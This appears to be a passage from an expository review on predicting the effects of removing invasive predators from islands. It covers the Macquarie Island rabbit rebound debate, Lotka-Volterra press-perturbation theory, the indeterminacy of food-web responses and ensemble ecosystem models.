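Sealers and other visitors introduced cats, rabbits, rats and mice to Macquarie Island, which lies between Australia and Antarctica. By the 1970s the cats were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year. From 1978 rangers infected the rabbits with myxoma virus, and the vegetation recovered as rabbit numbers fell. The Tasmanian parks service then eradicated the cats, finishing around 2000. Within a few years rabbits were abundant again and were stripping the slopes of vegetation.

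In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) blamed the damage on the removal of the cats, which they argued had kept the rabbits in check. Their evidence combined rabbit counts, vegetation plots and satellite images. They estimated that repairs would cost more than A$24 million, and urged conservation agencies to plan explicitly for indirect effects.

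Dowding, Murphy and colleagues (2009), in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, replied that the supply of virus had been running out at the same time. Supplies became irregular in 1999, and the laboratory made its last batch in October 2000. That batch expired in April 2002, but rangers kept using it over smaller and smaller areas until 2006. The statistical models behind the original claim included the virus only as present or absent, so a year with a few old vials counted the same as a year with a full campaign. In the models covering the longest period, the virus and rainfall were the best predictors of rabbit numbers, and cats became significant only when the virus variable was left out.

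Dowding and colleagues also doubted that cats could have controlled the rabbits. The rabbits had established themselves on an island that already had cats, and were abundant there in the 1970s despite the cats. Bergstrom and colleagues had calculated that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, but Dowding and colleagues pointed out that 2,000 female rabbits could produce almost 40,000 young in a year. They thought that several causes had acted together, including 20 years of plant regrowth, which gave the rabbits plenty to eat. They acknowledged that the virus might have reduced the rabbits enough for cats to then keep their numbers down, but had no evidence either way.

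They also denied that the rabbits had taken the managers by surprise. The 1996 cat eradication plan had recognised that rabbits might increase and had budgeted for the virus to control them, but the planners had not foreseen that the laboratory would stop making it. The parks service had intended since 1991 to deal with the rabbits and rodents once it had a workable method, so the A$24 million was not an extra cost of removing the cats.

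In their reply, *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues reran their models with the number of rabbits that rangers had shot each year with virus-soaked pellets. That number dropped in 2000, but in later years it was generally as high as before or higher. To allow for the expired virus stock, Bergstrom and colleagues set the figure to almost nothing from 2003 onwards. Removing the cats still had a significant effect, accounting for about 20,000 more rabbits on the lower of two sets of rabbit estimates and about 40,000 more on the higher. The virus had what they called a small effect on the lower set and no significant effect on the higher.

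They also answered the point about the 1970s. Cats then still had many seabirds to eat, but the seabirds later became scarce, and by 1997 rabbits were the cats' main food. If that is right, a cat's effect on the rabbits was a parameter that changed, and evidence from the 1970s could not show how strong it was in 2000.

The new analysis is less decisive than it looks. It gives the virus's effect per rabbit shot, but the effect of removing all the cats. On the lower estimates, each infected rabbit reduced the logarithm of rabbit numbers by 0.00034 and the absence of cats raised it by 0.165, so about 485 fewer infected rabbits a year would have had the same effect as removing the cats. In some years, the parks service's totals were large enough for a drop of that size to matter. The cats were also still recorded only as present or absent, so the effect estimated for them could include the effect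 of anything else that changed around 2000.

Bergstrom and colleagues agreed that the plan had mentioned a rabbit increase, though by their reading only in one sentence. They had never opposed eradicating the cats. The timing makes it impossible to say firmly whether removing the cats caused the increase, because two possible controls on the rabbits weakened together on one island, and there was no comparable period in which only one of them did. The cats probably mattered to some extent, but the data do not support blaming their removal alone.

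The rabbits had begun to decline again by 2008 and 2009, perhaps because they were running out of food. The parks service still went ahead with its plan to remove them, along with the rats and mice, using poisoned bait, a second rabbit virus and hunting dogs. It declared the island free of all three species in 2014. The vegetation has been recovering since. Grey petrels, which had begun nesting again in 2000 after more than 80 years away, occupied 152 burrows in 2012 and 183 in 2013. The vegetation's recovery does not settle the argument about the cats, because both sides agreed that rabbits were destroying the plants.

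### How many rats are too many?

On Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, managers began eradicating cats in 2010. Here too, rats might increase and eat more eggs and chicks of the red-tailed tropicbird, a seabird that nests on the ground. Removing the rats as well would be expensive and might fail, and nobody had the data to predict how they would respond to the loss of the cats. *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control* (Plein, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates how large an increase in rats would cancel the benefit of removing the cats.

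They began with a ratio:

η = (young hatched this season that survive to breeding age) / (adults lost during this season)

If η is below 1, the tropicbirds are not replacing themselves. Rats lower it by eating eggs and chicks, and cats lower it by eating chicks and adults. To estimate how many birds each predator eats, Plein and colleagues took the energy that a cat or rat needs per day, multiplied it by the share of its diet that consists of birds or eggs, and divided by the energy in one bird or egg. Setting η to 1 then gives the largest number of rats that the tropicbirds can withstand:

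maximum rats = critical rats − (cat equivalence × number of cats)

*Critical rats* is the limit on the number of rats when there are no cats, with a central estimate of 1,607. *Cat equivalence* is the number of rats that do as much harm as one cat, with a central estimate of 77. With ten cats on the island, the limit would be about 1,607 − 770 = 837 rats. With no rats, the limit would be about 21 cats.

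These numbers are very uncertain, with 95 per cent ranges of 103 to 5,910 for critical rats and 30 to 174 for cat equivalence. If rats increase by 77 for each cat removed, the birds are about as likely to lose as to gain, so a cautious manager would start controlling rats when the increase was closer to 30 per cat. Still, the method lets managers act on a count of rats instead of waiting years for a decline in tropicbirds that they might not detect in time.

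The model takes the share of birds in the cats' diet from the Galápagos and the share in the rats' diet from an island off southern New Zealand. Plein and colleagues found no figure for eggs, so they assumed that rats eat twice as much egg as chick. The model also treats all the rats on the tropicbirds' island as equally likely to raid nests. A population of 1,607 rats would average only about 12 per square kilometre across the island's 135 square kilometres, and black rats on tropical islands are often far more common. Either the rats alone are enough to make the tropicbirds decline, or many of them live too far from the nests to harm them. Counting rats near the colonies would help to show which.

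## Why the sign of a response is hard to predict

Managers who remove cats from an island usually need to know whether the number of birds will rise or fall, rather than exactly how many there will be. Even a correct list of who eats whom may not be enough to predict this. If cats harm birds by eating them but also help them by eating rats that prey on birds, the answer depends on which effect is stronger, and the list doesn't include that. In a large food web, one species may affect another through thousands of such routes.

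### From the interaction matrix to a forecast

A *press perturbation* is a sustained change imposed on one species, such as killing a tenth of a herd every year. In the generalised Lotka-Volterra equation, a press changes only the species' growth rate, r_i. To forecast the long-term result, ecologists compare the community's equilibrium population sizes before and after the change.

At a balance, the per-head growth of every species is zero. If r is the list of growth rates, N the list of population sizes and A the interaction matrix, this condition is

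r + A N = 0

Now suppose the growth rates change by dr and stay changed. The new population sizes must satisfy the same equation. Subtracting the old equation from the new one leaves dr + A dN = 0, so

dN = −A⁻¹ dr

The inverse matrix A⁻¹ undoes multiplication by A. The entry of −A⁻¹ in row i and column j is the long-term change in the abundance of species i for each unit added to the growth rate of species j. The formula is exact for Lotka-Volterra equations if no species dies out and the community settles at the new balance. For models with saturation or other curved relationships, it is a good approximation for small changes.

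Many studies instead use the *community matrix*, which gives effects on the growth of whole populations rather than on growth per head. *Characterizing species interactions to understand press perturbations* (Novak, Yeakel and colleagues, 2016) relates the two matrices by scaling with population sizes. Because population sizes are positive, both matrices give the same signs.

The interaction matrix A of a food web contains many zeros, because most species neither eat each other nor compete. Its inverse usually contains few, because a change in one species can affect nearly all the others indirectly. In *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, Iles and Novak (2016) write each entry of −A⁻¹ as a sum over paths of every length from one species to another, starting with the direct link. A path's contribution is the product of the effects along it, divided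 by the self-limitation of each species it passes through. This contribution is negative if the path has an odd number of harmful links and positive otherwise, so the sign of the total depends on whether the negative or positive contributions add up to more.

### Cats, rats and birds

An invented island shows the cancellation in its simplest form. Managers set the number of cats, C. The rats, R, and the birds, B, then settle where

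r_R − sR − qC = 0

r_B − B − pR − cC = 0

Here s is how strongly crowding slows the rats' growth, q is the effect of a cat on rats, p is the effect of a rat on birds, and c is the direct effect of a cat on birds. The first equation gives R = (r_R − qC)/s. Putting that into the second and asking how B changes with C gives

dB/dC = −c + pq/s

The term −c is the direct effect of each extra cat on the birds. The other term is the indirect effect through the rats. Each extra cat lowers the number of rats by q/s, and the loss of each rat benefits the birds by p.

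Let c = 0.3, p = 0.5 and q = 0.4. If s = 1, then dB/dC = −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, and removing cats helps the birds. If s = 0.5, then dB/dC = −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1, and removing cats harms them. The sign changes at about s = 0.67. Here s describes how quickly rats run short of food and space as they become more common. Researchers could measure everything the cats and rats eat without error and still give the managers the wrong advice, because those measurements don't determine s.

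The example leaves out the food that rats get from birds. Suppose each bird raises the rats' growth by b. An effect can now pass from birds to rats and back any number of times, so there are infinitely many paths. Each circuit multiplies the effect by −pb/s, and adding up all the circuits divides the original answer by 1 + pb/s. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the response falls from 0.1 to about 0.09. This loop weakens the response without changing its sign, but in larger webs a loop may affect some paths and not others, and so change the sign of their sum.

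*Mutual Linearity in Nonlinear Population Dynamics* (2026) shows that when people intervene on one species in a Lotka-Volterra model, the other species respond in fixed proportions, whether people shoot the first species, poison it or change what it eats. In a community of n species, the equations of the other n − 1 species stay the same and confine the possible equilibria to a straight line. The intervention only determines how far along that line the community moves. A partial cull of cats on the invented island would therefore reveal the sign of the response to removing them all, if managers waited long enough. Real cats and rats may not follow this rule, because their appetites saturate and their diets change as prey becomes scarce.

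### How precise the numbers must be

Field ecologists often do well to know the strength of an interaction to within an order of magnitude. On the invented island, the sign of the bird population's response depends on whether pq/(cs) is above or below 1. The ratio is 0.67 when s = 1. If each of the four numbers could be about three times too high or too low, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.007 to 67. If the errors are also independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the forecast has the wrong sign about 38 per cent of the time, even for this one population with only two paths leading to it.

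Yodzis (1988), in *The Indeterminacy of Ecological Interactions as Perceived Through Perturbation Experiments*, examined the same difficulty in whole food webs. He took the links in a web as known, drew the interaction strengths at random within plausible limits, inverted the resulting matrix, and repeated this to see whether the responses kept their signs. Many responses changed sign when the strengths were known only to within an order of magnitude. It was also unclear which species would respond most, so managers could not tell which ones to watch.

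Inversion can also magnify small errors, as *Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths* (2015) notes. According to *Spectral properties and phase diagrams of sparse antagonistic random matrices* (2026), responses become extremely large when A is close to having no inverse, which happens when the community barely resists some combination of population changes. On the invented island, this happens as s approaches zero. If crowding hardly slows the rats, the loss of one cat allows a huge increase in rats, and a small error in s produces a large error in the forecast.

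In *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011) used real and simulated webs to show that predictions quickly become unreliable at about 25 pairwise interactions, unless researchers know the interaction strengths very accurately. Aufderheide and colleagues later cited this limit as 25 species, which is a much looser limit. Eight species have 28 possible pairs, so a densely connected community of eight could already exceed 25 interactions.

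The supplement to the 2011 paper, *Calculating the weighted-predictions matrix of loop analysis*, lists 17 food webs from places such as Chesapeake Bay, a Puerto Rican rainforest and a Californian desert. After the researchers merged species with identical predators and prey, the webs had between 67 and 1,507 links. Forecasts based only on the sign of each link were correct 50 to 60 per cent of the time, and for ten of the webs they were no better than a coin toss. Forecasts that used order-of-magnitude estimates of the links' strengths were only slightly better on average.

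A forecast counted as correct in this test if it agreed with a simulated community whose interaction strengths the researchers had chosen. Nobody perturbed the rainforest to check. The results therefore show how much uncertainty about interaction strengths matters if the equations are right. Real forecasts could be worse, because the test excludes errors from missing species, changing behaviour and wrong equations. They could also be better, if real interaction strengths follow patterns that random draws don't reproduce.

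### Why short experiments mislead

Trying an intervention on a small scale, instead of calculating the response, can also mislead, because the paths act at different speeds. When managers remove one cat from the invented island with s = 0.5, the birds' growth rate rises by 0.3 at once, because the rats have not yet had time to breed. The number of rats then climbs by 0.8, which eventually lowers the birds' growth rate by 0.4. A researcher who stopped the trial early would report a benefit, even though the eventual effect is a net fall of 0.1.

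Yodzis warned that short experiments are of no use for estimating long-term effects. *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions* (Attayde and Hansson, 2001) gives a version of his rule of thumb, in which a press perturbation should last at least twice the generation time of the longest-lived prey. For a community with long-lived seabirds, the experiment would have to last decades.

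Attayde and Hansson ran a shorter experiment to see how consistent the responses were. They hung eight plastic enclosures in water, each holding about three cubic metres, and put three small perch in each of four enclosures. They counted the plankton after 14 and 28 days. Comparing every enclosure with fish to every one without gave them 16 estimates of the effect on each kind of plankton, which they used to simulate 10,000 possible outcomes. They called an effect positive or negative only if at least 90 per cent of the outcomes had that sign.

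Most effects did not pass this test. After 14 days, the typical response was strongly positive for one alga, *Snowella*, and strongly negative for another, *Ankyra*, but neither sign was reliable. After 28 days, the fish had a clear positive effect on the growth of animal plankton as a whole, even though perch of that size eat it. This fits Yodzis's warning that adding predators need not reduce their prey, but the experiment was far too short to show whether the increase would last.

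A large but inconsistent effect can also look like no effect. If a species increases in half the enclosures and declines in the other half, the average change may be close to zero, and the result of a conventional statistical test will not be significant. The manager of a single island would still see either a large increase or a large decline.

The responses became more consistent as the experiment went on and when Attayde and Hansson grouped species together. The total for all algae was easier to predict than the number of any one species. Coarse models may therefore be more reliable for coarse questions, such as how a whole group will respond, but they are little help to someone trying to save a single species, such as a petrel.

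### Forecasts from signs alone

In principle, researchers could measure the whole matrix by pressing each of the n species separately and recording all n responses each time. Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2003), in *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, found only two published cases of this being done in nature: Oswald Schmitz's study of a simple food web in an old field (abandoned farmland) and a study of a university lawn. Even in the old field, predictions from the inverse matrix were highly uncertain. Schmitz concluded that a single plot could respond in the opposite direction to the one expected, and that averaging such plots could hide strong effects.

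Dambacher and colleagues therefore developed a method that needs no strengths at all:

1. Enter +1 in the matrix for each helpful effect, −1 for each harmful one and 0 where there is none.
2. For each pair of species, count the positive and negative contributions to the response. Each contribution combines a path between the two species with the feedback among the species that are not on the path.
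3. Divide the difference between the two counts by their total. The result, which they call the prediction weight, is 1 if all the contributions agree and 0 if they are evenly split.

For birds and cats on the invented island, one contribution is negative and one is positive, so the weight is 0, which correctly indicates that the response can't be predicted without more information. With three positive contributions and one negative, the weight would be (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Dambacher and colleagues tested the weights on 18 model communities of five or ten variables, drawing the interaction strengths at random over two orders of magnitude. They concluded that 0.5 was a reasonable threshold for trusting a predicted sign.

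In one published plankton model with five variables, eight of the 25 responses had a weight of 1, five had a weight of 0, and the rest fell in between. A manager can use these weights to see which forecasts would survive almost any error in the measurements. But Dambacher and colleagues drew their conclusion that community structure is of overriding importance from small models. Koslicki and Novak (2017) point out in *Exact probabilities for the indeterminacy of complex networks* that in larger webs the positive and negative contributions become so numerous that they nearly balance, and the weights shrink towards zero.

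Koslicki and Novak also show that adding one link to a food web can make the signs of responses depend on the strengths of the interactions. In a chain of four species, where each eats only the one below it, every response has a fixed sign whatever those strengths are. This is no longer true if the top predator also eats the species two steps down, as cats do when they eat both rats and birds. In the paper's numerical example, reducing the benefit that the top predator gets from this extra prey from 0.045 to 0.005 reversed the signs of two of the 16 responses, including the top predator's own response to an increase in the predator below it.

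They derived an exact formula for when an error in one link will reverse a given response, so researchers can find the links that most need careful measurement without running thousands of simulations. But even when the sign of a response is reliable, its size may not be. For the link strengths they used, errors changed the sizes of the responses more in the chain than in the web with the extra link, even though they could never change the signs in the chain.

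Giordano and Altafini (2017), in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*, showed that the signs of responses are fixed in any community where every closed loop of effects between species contains an even number of harmful links. Communities in which all the species help one another, such as plants and their pollinators in a simple model, always meet this condition, so boosting one species never reduces another. Most food webs fail it, because a predator harms its prey and the prey helps its predator, which makes a loop with one harmful link. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the four-species chain fails it and still has fixed signs.

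For other communities, researchers can use a test that needs only ranges, not exact values. They calculate the response at every combination of the lowest and highest plausible values of the interactions. If the sign is the same for all of these combinations, it is the same everywhere in between. For example, if only s is uncertain on the invented island, and it lies between 0.7 and 1, the response of birds to an extra cat is between −0.014 and −0.1, so removing cats helps the birds. If s could be as low as 0.5, the test would show that the sign is uncertain. With 20 uncertain interactions there are about a million combinations, which a computer can check, but wide ranges will often leave the sign undecided.

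### A few strong links

Yodzis drew interaction strengths from the same distributions whatever the size of the web, as did Novak and colleagues. Iles and Novak suspected that this made webs look less predictable than they are. An animal's metabolic rate per gram falls as its body mass rises, roughly in proportion to mass to the power of −0.25, and this limits how much it can eat and grow. Iles and Novak built thousands of model webs, starting with 10 to 60 species, assigned body sizes based on real predators and prey, and ran each model until the populations settled. They then added errors of up to a factor of ten to the interaction strengths and checked how often the responses kept their original signs.

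Forecasts still became less reliable as the number of species grew. But for a given number of species, they became more reliable as more of the possible feeding links were present, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. The body-size rules produced a few strong interactions and many weak ones, and this imbalance was greater in more complex webs. Since the strength of a path is the product of its links' strengths, one weak link is enough to make the whole path weak. Most long paths therefore contributed little, and direct effects more often decided the sign. Iles and Novak supported this explanation by placing the strengths from complex webs in other webs without changing the links, which improved forecasts for those webs too.

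Accurately measuring only the strongest 5 per cent of interactions also made a large difference, especially in large, densely linked webs. In the 2011 study, accurate values for the strongest half had not helped much. Iles and Novak also cite experiments on 18 rocky shores, in which indirect effects accounted for 22 to 68 per cent of the change. Larger webs had more indirect effects, but the overall influence of these effects was no greater.

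However, forecasts were still only slightly better than a coin toss in large webs where few of the possible links exist, and ecologists generally think that large natural webs are like this. Iles and Novak suggest that field researchers may have missed many weak links. If so, the usual practice of leaving out weak interactions and merging similar species may make forecasts worse. This is consistent with the perch experiment, where grouped totals were easier to predict, because a total can be steadier than its parts even if forecasting it requires modeling the parts. The body-size rules also have exceptions, and a species that breaks them, such as the sea otter with its very high metabolism, may be the one that matters most.

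Aufderheide and colleagues proposed a way to decide which species to measure. Researchers first make a rough matrix and score each species on its influence on others and its sensitivity to them. They then measure the species with the highest combined score more carefully, update the matrix and repeat. In simulated webs of 50 species, measuring 20 per cent of the species in this order gave forecasts about as good as measuring 60 to 80 per cent in random order. The species most worth measuring were usually long-lived top predators with varied diets. But the simulations began with errors of only about 10 per cent and reduced them to 2 per cent. Few field studies start with such good data, and with errors of a factor of ten, the first scores might identify the wrong species.

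The forecast for Gatun Lake shows how much indirect paths can add to a model's errors. It was right about the changes in the four groups at the bottom of the food web, and about the declines in silversides, tetras, and three groups of predators (bigmouth sleepers, tarpon, and herons and kingfishers). Most of these changes follow from simple reasoning. The peacock bass eats small fish, so small fish decline, the things they eat increase, and other predators have less food.

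The model departed from this reasoning for two groups. It predicted that black terns would gain from the decline of competing predators, and that mollies and mosquitofish would gain from the decline of tetras, but both groups declined. It also predicted a decline in the blackbelt cichlid, which increased. Coin tosses would get nine or more of the 12 signs right about one time in 14. On this lake, the model did worst on indirect effects, which are the reason for using a matrix.

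### What Lotka-Volterra models do constrain

Some properties of a community are easier to constrain than the response of a single species. Katayama and Ito (2026), in *Linear response in generalized Lotka-Volterra systems with a finite number of species*, derived limits on how slowly a small disturbance dies away, how fast it can grow at first, and how rapidly the populations can oscillate. Earlier theory treated interactions as random numbers in an infinitely large community. The new limits hold for any number of species, without assuming that interactions are random.

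Katayama and Ito derived these limits by splitting the effects between each pair of species, weighted by abundance, into a part that is the same in both directions and a part that is opposite. Competitors harm each other, so the first part is large, which allows disturbances to grow. A predator and its prey affect each other in opposite ways, and this second part allows faster oscillations. The limits held in all 232 food-web models they checked, and were informative about early growth and oscillation but looser for long-term stability.

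None of this determines the sign of a response to a press. The invented island returns to its balance after a small disturbance, without oscillating, whether s is 1 or 0.5. But removing the cats helps the birds at one value of s and harms them at the other.

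## Models that fit the same data and disagree about the intervention

Ecologists usually estimate parameters such as s, the strength of crowding among the rats on the invented island, by *calibration*. They count the animals for some years and adjust the parameters until the model's output matches the counts. Often many different sets of parameters match equally well, and ecologists call such a model *non-identifiable*. The matching sets may predict opposite effects for an action that nobody took during the years of counting.

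### What the counts leave open

Suppose the island always has exactly one cat, and s = 1. The rats' growth per head is then r_R − q − R. This equals 2 − R if r_R = 2.4 and q = 0.4, and also if r_R = 2.8 and q = 0.8. The rat population follows the same course in both cases, so even perfect counts could not show which is true unless the number of cats changed. But with c = 0.3 and p = 0.5 as before, the birds' response to an extra cat is −0.1 in the first case and +0.1 in the second, so removing the cat would help the birds in the first case and harm them in the second.

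*Fitting stochastic predator-prey models using both population density and kill rate data* (2019) examines predator and prey populations that fluctuate randomly around a fixed equilibrium. In this case, population counts alone may not be enough to identify the average strength of the interaction, and researchers may also need records of how many prey the predators kill.

A model can also fit the data well when its equations are wrong. In *Higher-order interactions in ecology can be hidden in plain sight*, Calleja-Solanas, Lamata-Otín and colleagues (2026) generated abundances from a model with interactions among more than two species at a time. In some scenarios, a pairwise Lotka-Volterra model reproduced the abundances accurately, even though it lacked those interactions.

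Researchers often deal with non-identifiability by simplifying the model until the data determine every parameter, but the resulting values may be precise and wrong. In *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025) simulated cells growing in a dish, with one true growth rate and a rule for how crowding slows growth, then fitted a model with a simpler crowding rule. The fits were excellent and the growth rate estimates were precise, but they changed with the starting number of cells, so a researcher comparing two dishes that started with different numbers would have concluded that they held different kinds of cell.

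### 110 laboratory ecosystems

Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues looked for the same problem in real data in *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (2024). They used existing experiments on ciliates, single-celled organisms that live in water. Each *microcosm*, or miniature ecosystem, ran for 19 days under controlled conditions while researchers estimated the number of each species daily from video, which gave better data than most conservation managers ever have. Botelho and colleagues used the 110 microcosms with three to five viable species.

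Botelho and colleagues fitted the generalised Lotka-Volterra equation to each microcosm. A three-species model has 15 parameters (three growth rates, nine interaction values and three starting numbers), and a five-species model has 35. They started from many random parameter sets and used a computer to adjust each one until no small change improved the fit. They kept the best tenth and continued until they had 500 models for each microcosm. The 500 fits looked about equally good by eye. In one three-species microcosm, two models with very similar parameters gave quite different forecasts within three days, while two with very different parameters gave similar ones.

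They tested the forecasts by fitting models to the first 18 days and comparing the predictions of the best 50 for each microcosm with the counts on day 19. None came within 25 per cent of the count for every species. This test is strict, because one stray count is enough to fail a model. If each of five species had an independent 50 per cent chance of passing, all five would pass only about 3 per cent of the time. But the fitted models also had a slightly larger typical error, and more variable errors, than a forecast of no change from day 18 to day 19, which is harder to excuse.

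Botelho and colleagues then simulated an intervention by lowering the growth rate of one species in each of the 500 models. They ran each model for three more days with and without this change, and recorded whether each of the other species ended up higher or lower. They called a prediction unambiguous if at least 85 per cent of the models gave the same direction, and 91 per cent of the predictions were ambiguous. The type of interaction between species (whether they competed, helped each other or one ate the other) was clearly consistent across the models in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. This inconsistency probably explains most of the ambiguity, since the response over three days depends largely on the direct effect of one species on another.

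Nobody perturbed the microcosms, so the 91 per cent measures disagreement between models rather than prediction error. We don't know whether a majority prediction, or even a unanimous one, was right. Some of the ambiguity may be correct, because when one species has almost no effect on another, good models should split fairly evenly between a tiny increase and a tiny decrease. A manager would not need to worry about either. The study compared the models with real events only in its one-day forecasts, so the paper's title is stronger than its evidence.

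### The case for using uncertain models

In *Informing management decisions for ecological networks*, Adams, Sisson and colleagues (2020) had reached a more hopeful conclusion from simulations. They generated 1,000 food webs of two to nine species using Lotka-Volterra equations, and simulated 20 years of monitoring with errors added to the counts. They fitted models to these counts, keeping the full range of plausible parameters. Then they eradicated one predator and asked whether each remaining species would be more or less abundant ten years later than without the eradication.

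The forecasts of abundance were often poor, and many interaction strengths remained uncertain even with annual counts and a 10 per cent measurement error. But the models predicted the direction of the effect correctly more than 70 per cent of the time, even with counts every four years and a 40 per cent error. Making the counts more accurate improved the forecasts more than making them more frequent.

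Adams and colleagues compare the 70 per cent with the 50 per cent that guessing would achieve. This comparison is generous because they gave the models the correct list of who eats whom, and some answers follow from that list without any population counts. In a web of one predator and one prey, for example, removing the predator always leaves more prey. When they fitted models with too many feeding links, accuracy fell but stayed above 65 per cent. They also assumed that the Lotka-Volterra equations were exactly right and that the only randomness came from counting errors, which they describe as a best case.

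The two groups agree that calibration leaves many interactions undetermined and that forecasts of abundance are unreliable. They disagree about whether the direction of a response is still predictable enough to act on, partly because they apply different standards of proof. If 75 per cent of the fitted models predict an increase, Adams and colleagues would count that as useful information, while Botelho and colleagues would call it ambiguous. The groups also built different prior knowledge into their models, because Botelho and colleagues inferred the sign of every interaction from the data. Botelho and colleagues also reject the kind of test that Adams and colleagues ran, arguing that fitting a model to data generated by that same model hides any error in its equations.

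This last objection is sound, but it doesn't show that a model with the right feeding links would fail on real data. To find out, someone would have to supply those links, fit the models, then remove a species from the microcosms. Meanwhile, a 70 per cent chance of being right may be enough for a cull that managers can stop, but much too low for an irreversible release.

Some decisions need very little of this information. *Recent advances of quantitative modelling to support invasive species eradication on islands*, a review by Christopher Baker and Michael Bode, suggests asking first whether current knowledge is enough to choose an action. It reports that current knowledge is sometimes enough for simplified islands with one native species and two invaders. If one invader preys on the other, it is best to remove the predator first. If the invaders are a top predator and a smaller predator,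 it is generally best to remove both together.

### Ensembles built without counts

Many places have no usable series of counts. For these, Baker, Gordon and Bode (2016), in *Ensemble ecosystem modeling for predicting ecosystem response to predator reintroduction*, introduced a method that replaces the missing data with assumptions about how the whole community behaves. It works as follows:

1. List the species and the sign of each known effect between them.
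2. Draw every growth rate and interaction strength at random from a plausible range.
3. Calculate the populations at which the community would balance, and discard the draw unless all of them are positive. Ecologists call this condition *feasibility*, and it means that the species can coexist.
4. Discard the draw unless the community would return to that balance after a small disturbance, which is the condition of *stability*. Mathematically, every eigenvalue of the community matrix must have a negative real part, so that disturbances shrink.
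5. Repeat until there are enough models, simulate the intervention in each, and count how many predict an increase in each species and how many a decline.

Few draws pass, and *Unlocking ensemble ecosystem modelling for large and complex networks* (Vollert, Drovandi and Adams, 2023) cites a 15-species case in which fewer than one in a million did. The paper's faster method gradually adjusts the draws that come closest to passing, and in one case it cut the computing time from 108 days to six hours.

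If 80 per cent of the models predict more birds, birds will not necessarily increase after 80 per cent of such interventions. The percentage depends on the ranges and conditions chosen in steps 2 to 4.

Ben Raymond and colleagues had already used a related method to model the eradication of rabbits, rats and mice on Macquarie Island. The group included Dana Bergstrom, who had blamed the island's rabbit damage on the earlier removal of cats. They used only the general structure of the food web and combined results from many possible models. According to the summary reprinted in ACAP's *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* (2011), removing only one or two of the pests generally left the native species still being damaged, while removing all three led to the recovery of tall tussock vegetation and nesting seabirds.

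Pyper reports in *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight* that the mice survived in nearly half of the modelled scenarios that targeted all three pests. Rats are thought to keep mouse numbers down on parts of the island, so killing the rats would help any mice that escaped the poison. Redpolls and starlings, two non-native birds, might also increase.

The mice died out along with the rabbits and rats. That doesn't count strongly against a forecast that was split almost evenly, especially since the result also depended on how thoroughly the bait covered the island, which is not a property of the food web. The models also didn't guide the original decision, because the operation began in 2006 (Springer, 2016, *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*) and Raymond and colleagues published in 2011. Their results supported a plan already in progress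 and identified what to watch for.

### Are stability and coexistence safe assumptions?

Feasibility and stability describe a model's long-term behavior, so nobody can observe them directly on an island. They also may not hold in the places where managers most want forecasts. A community that a new predator is destroying may have no equilibrium at which every species survives. Requiring one excludes the models in which the predator drives a native species extinct, and preventing that extinction may be the reason for intervening.

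Vollert, Drovandi and Adams (2024), in *Ecosystem knowledge should replace coexistence and stability assumptions in ecological network modelling*, tested how much these assumptions matter. They modelled a food web from semi-arid Australia with eight groups of species and simulated removing half the dingoes. With the usual assumptions of coexistence and stability, 92 per cent of the models predicted fewer small vertebrates after 35 days than if no dingoes had been removed.

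They then tried limits that experts on the area could supply. When they kept the stability requirement but required equilibrium populations to be realistic in size, only 55 per cent of the models predicted a decline. When they dropped the equilibrium requirement and required only that populations stay within realistic limits for a set period, 64 per cent did. Also limiting how fast populations could change raised this to 66 per cent. About half of the models that behaved realistically over the set period would have failed the usual tests of feasibility and stability.

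Vollert and colleagues had no real dingo cull to compare these figures with, so the 92 per cent could still be closer to the truth. But most of the confidence in it came from unchecked assumptions. Experts' estimates of population sizes can be wrong too, though they draw on observations of the animals.

### The forecast trap

*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) shows that choosing the rival model that forecasts best can lead to worse decisions, even when the models are forecasting new data that were not used to fit them. Managers rarely choose a model on its forecasts alone, however.

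One example is a simulated fishery whose manager sets a yearly catch limit to maximize the long-term harvest. If future catches count as much as present ones and random variation is small, the best policy is to hold the stock at the size where it grows fastest. The policy therefore depends on where the growth curve peaks, and hardly at all on its height.

Suppose a fish stock grows fastest at 500 tonnes. A model that halves the true growth at every stock size will forecast badly, but its peak is still at 500 tonnes, so it gives the right policy. Another model may be closer to the true growth at most stock sizes, and so forecast better, but have its peak at 300 tonnes. A manager who trusts it will overfish. Catches and stocks will then match the forecasts year after year, because the manager never lets the stock grow to a size where the model is badly wrong.

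Learning from experience led the manager in Boettiger's simulation to a worse policy. The manager began 99 per cent confident in the model with the right policy and updated that confidence each year by comparing both models' forecasts with the stock. After one round, the manager was almost certain of the other model. Boettiger puts the loss at 58 per cent of the value that the better policy would have earned. With 42 candidate models, the loss was 32 per cent.

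In the other example, striped bass and cormorants both eat herring. The manager wants to conserve the cormorants and harvest the fish, but can't count the herring. A model with the correct feeding links accurately forecast the bass and cormorants, including their steady decline under the fishing policy derived from it. That policy achieved 38 per cent of the best possible result. A model that left out the link between bass and herring made much less accurate forecasts, but its policy was almost as good as possible.

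Boettiger built these cases to show that the trap can exist, and says they cannot show how common it is. The trap also disappears in the single-species fishery if the candidates include the true model, which would both forecast well and give the right policy. Real managers never have the true model, but they can look for a policy that gives acceptable results under many models, or try something that none of the models recommends. For example, cutting the catch for a few years would let the stock grow and expose the error in the model that had forecast well. Conservation managers can similarly experiment with a partial cull, but they can't undo the release of a control agent once it has begun to spread.

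## Rare species with large effects

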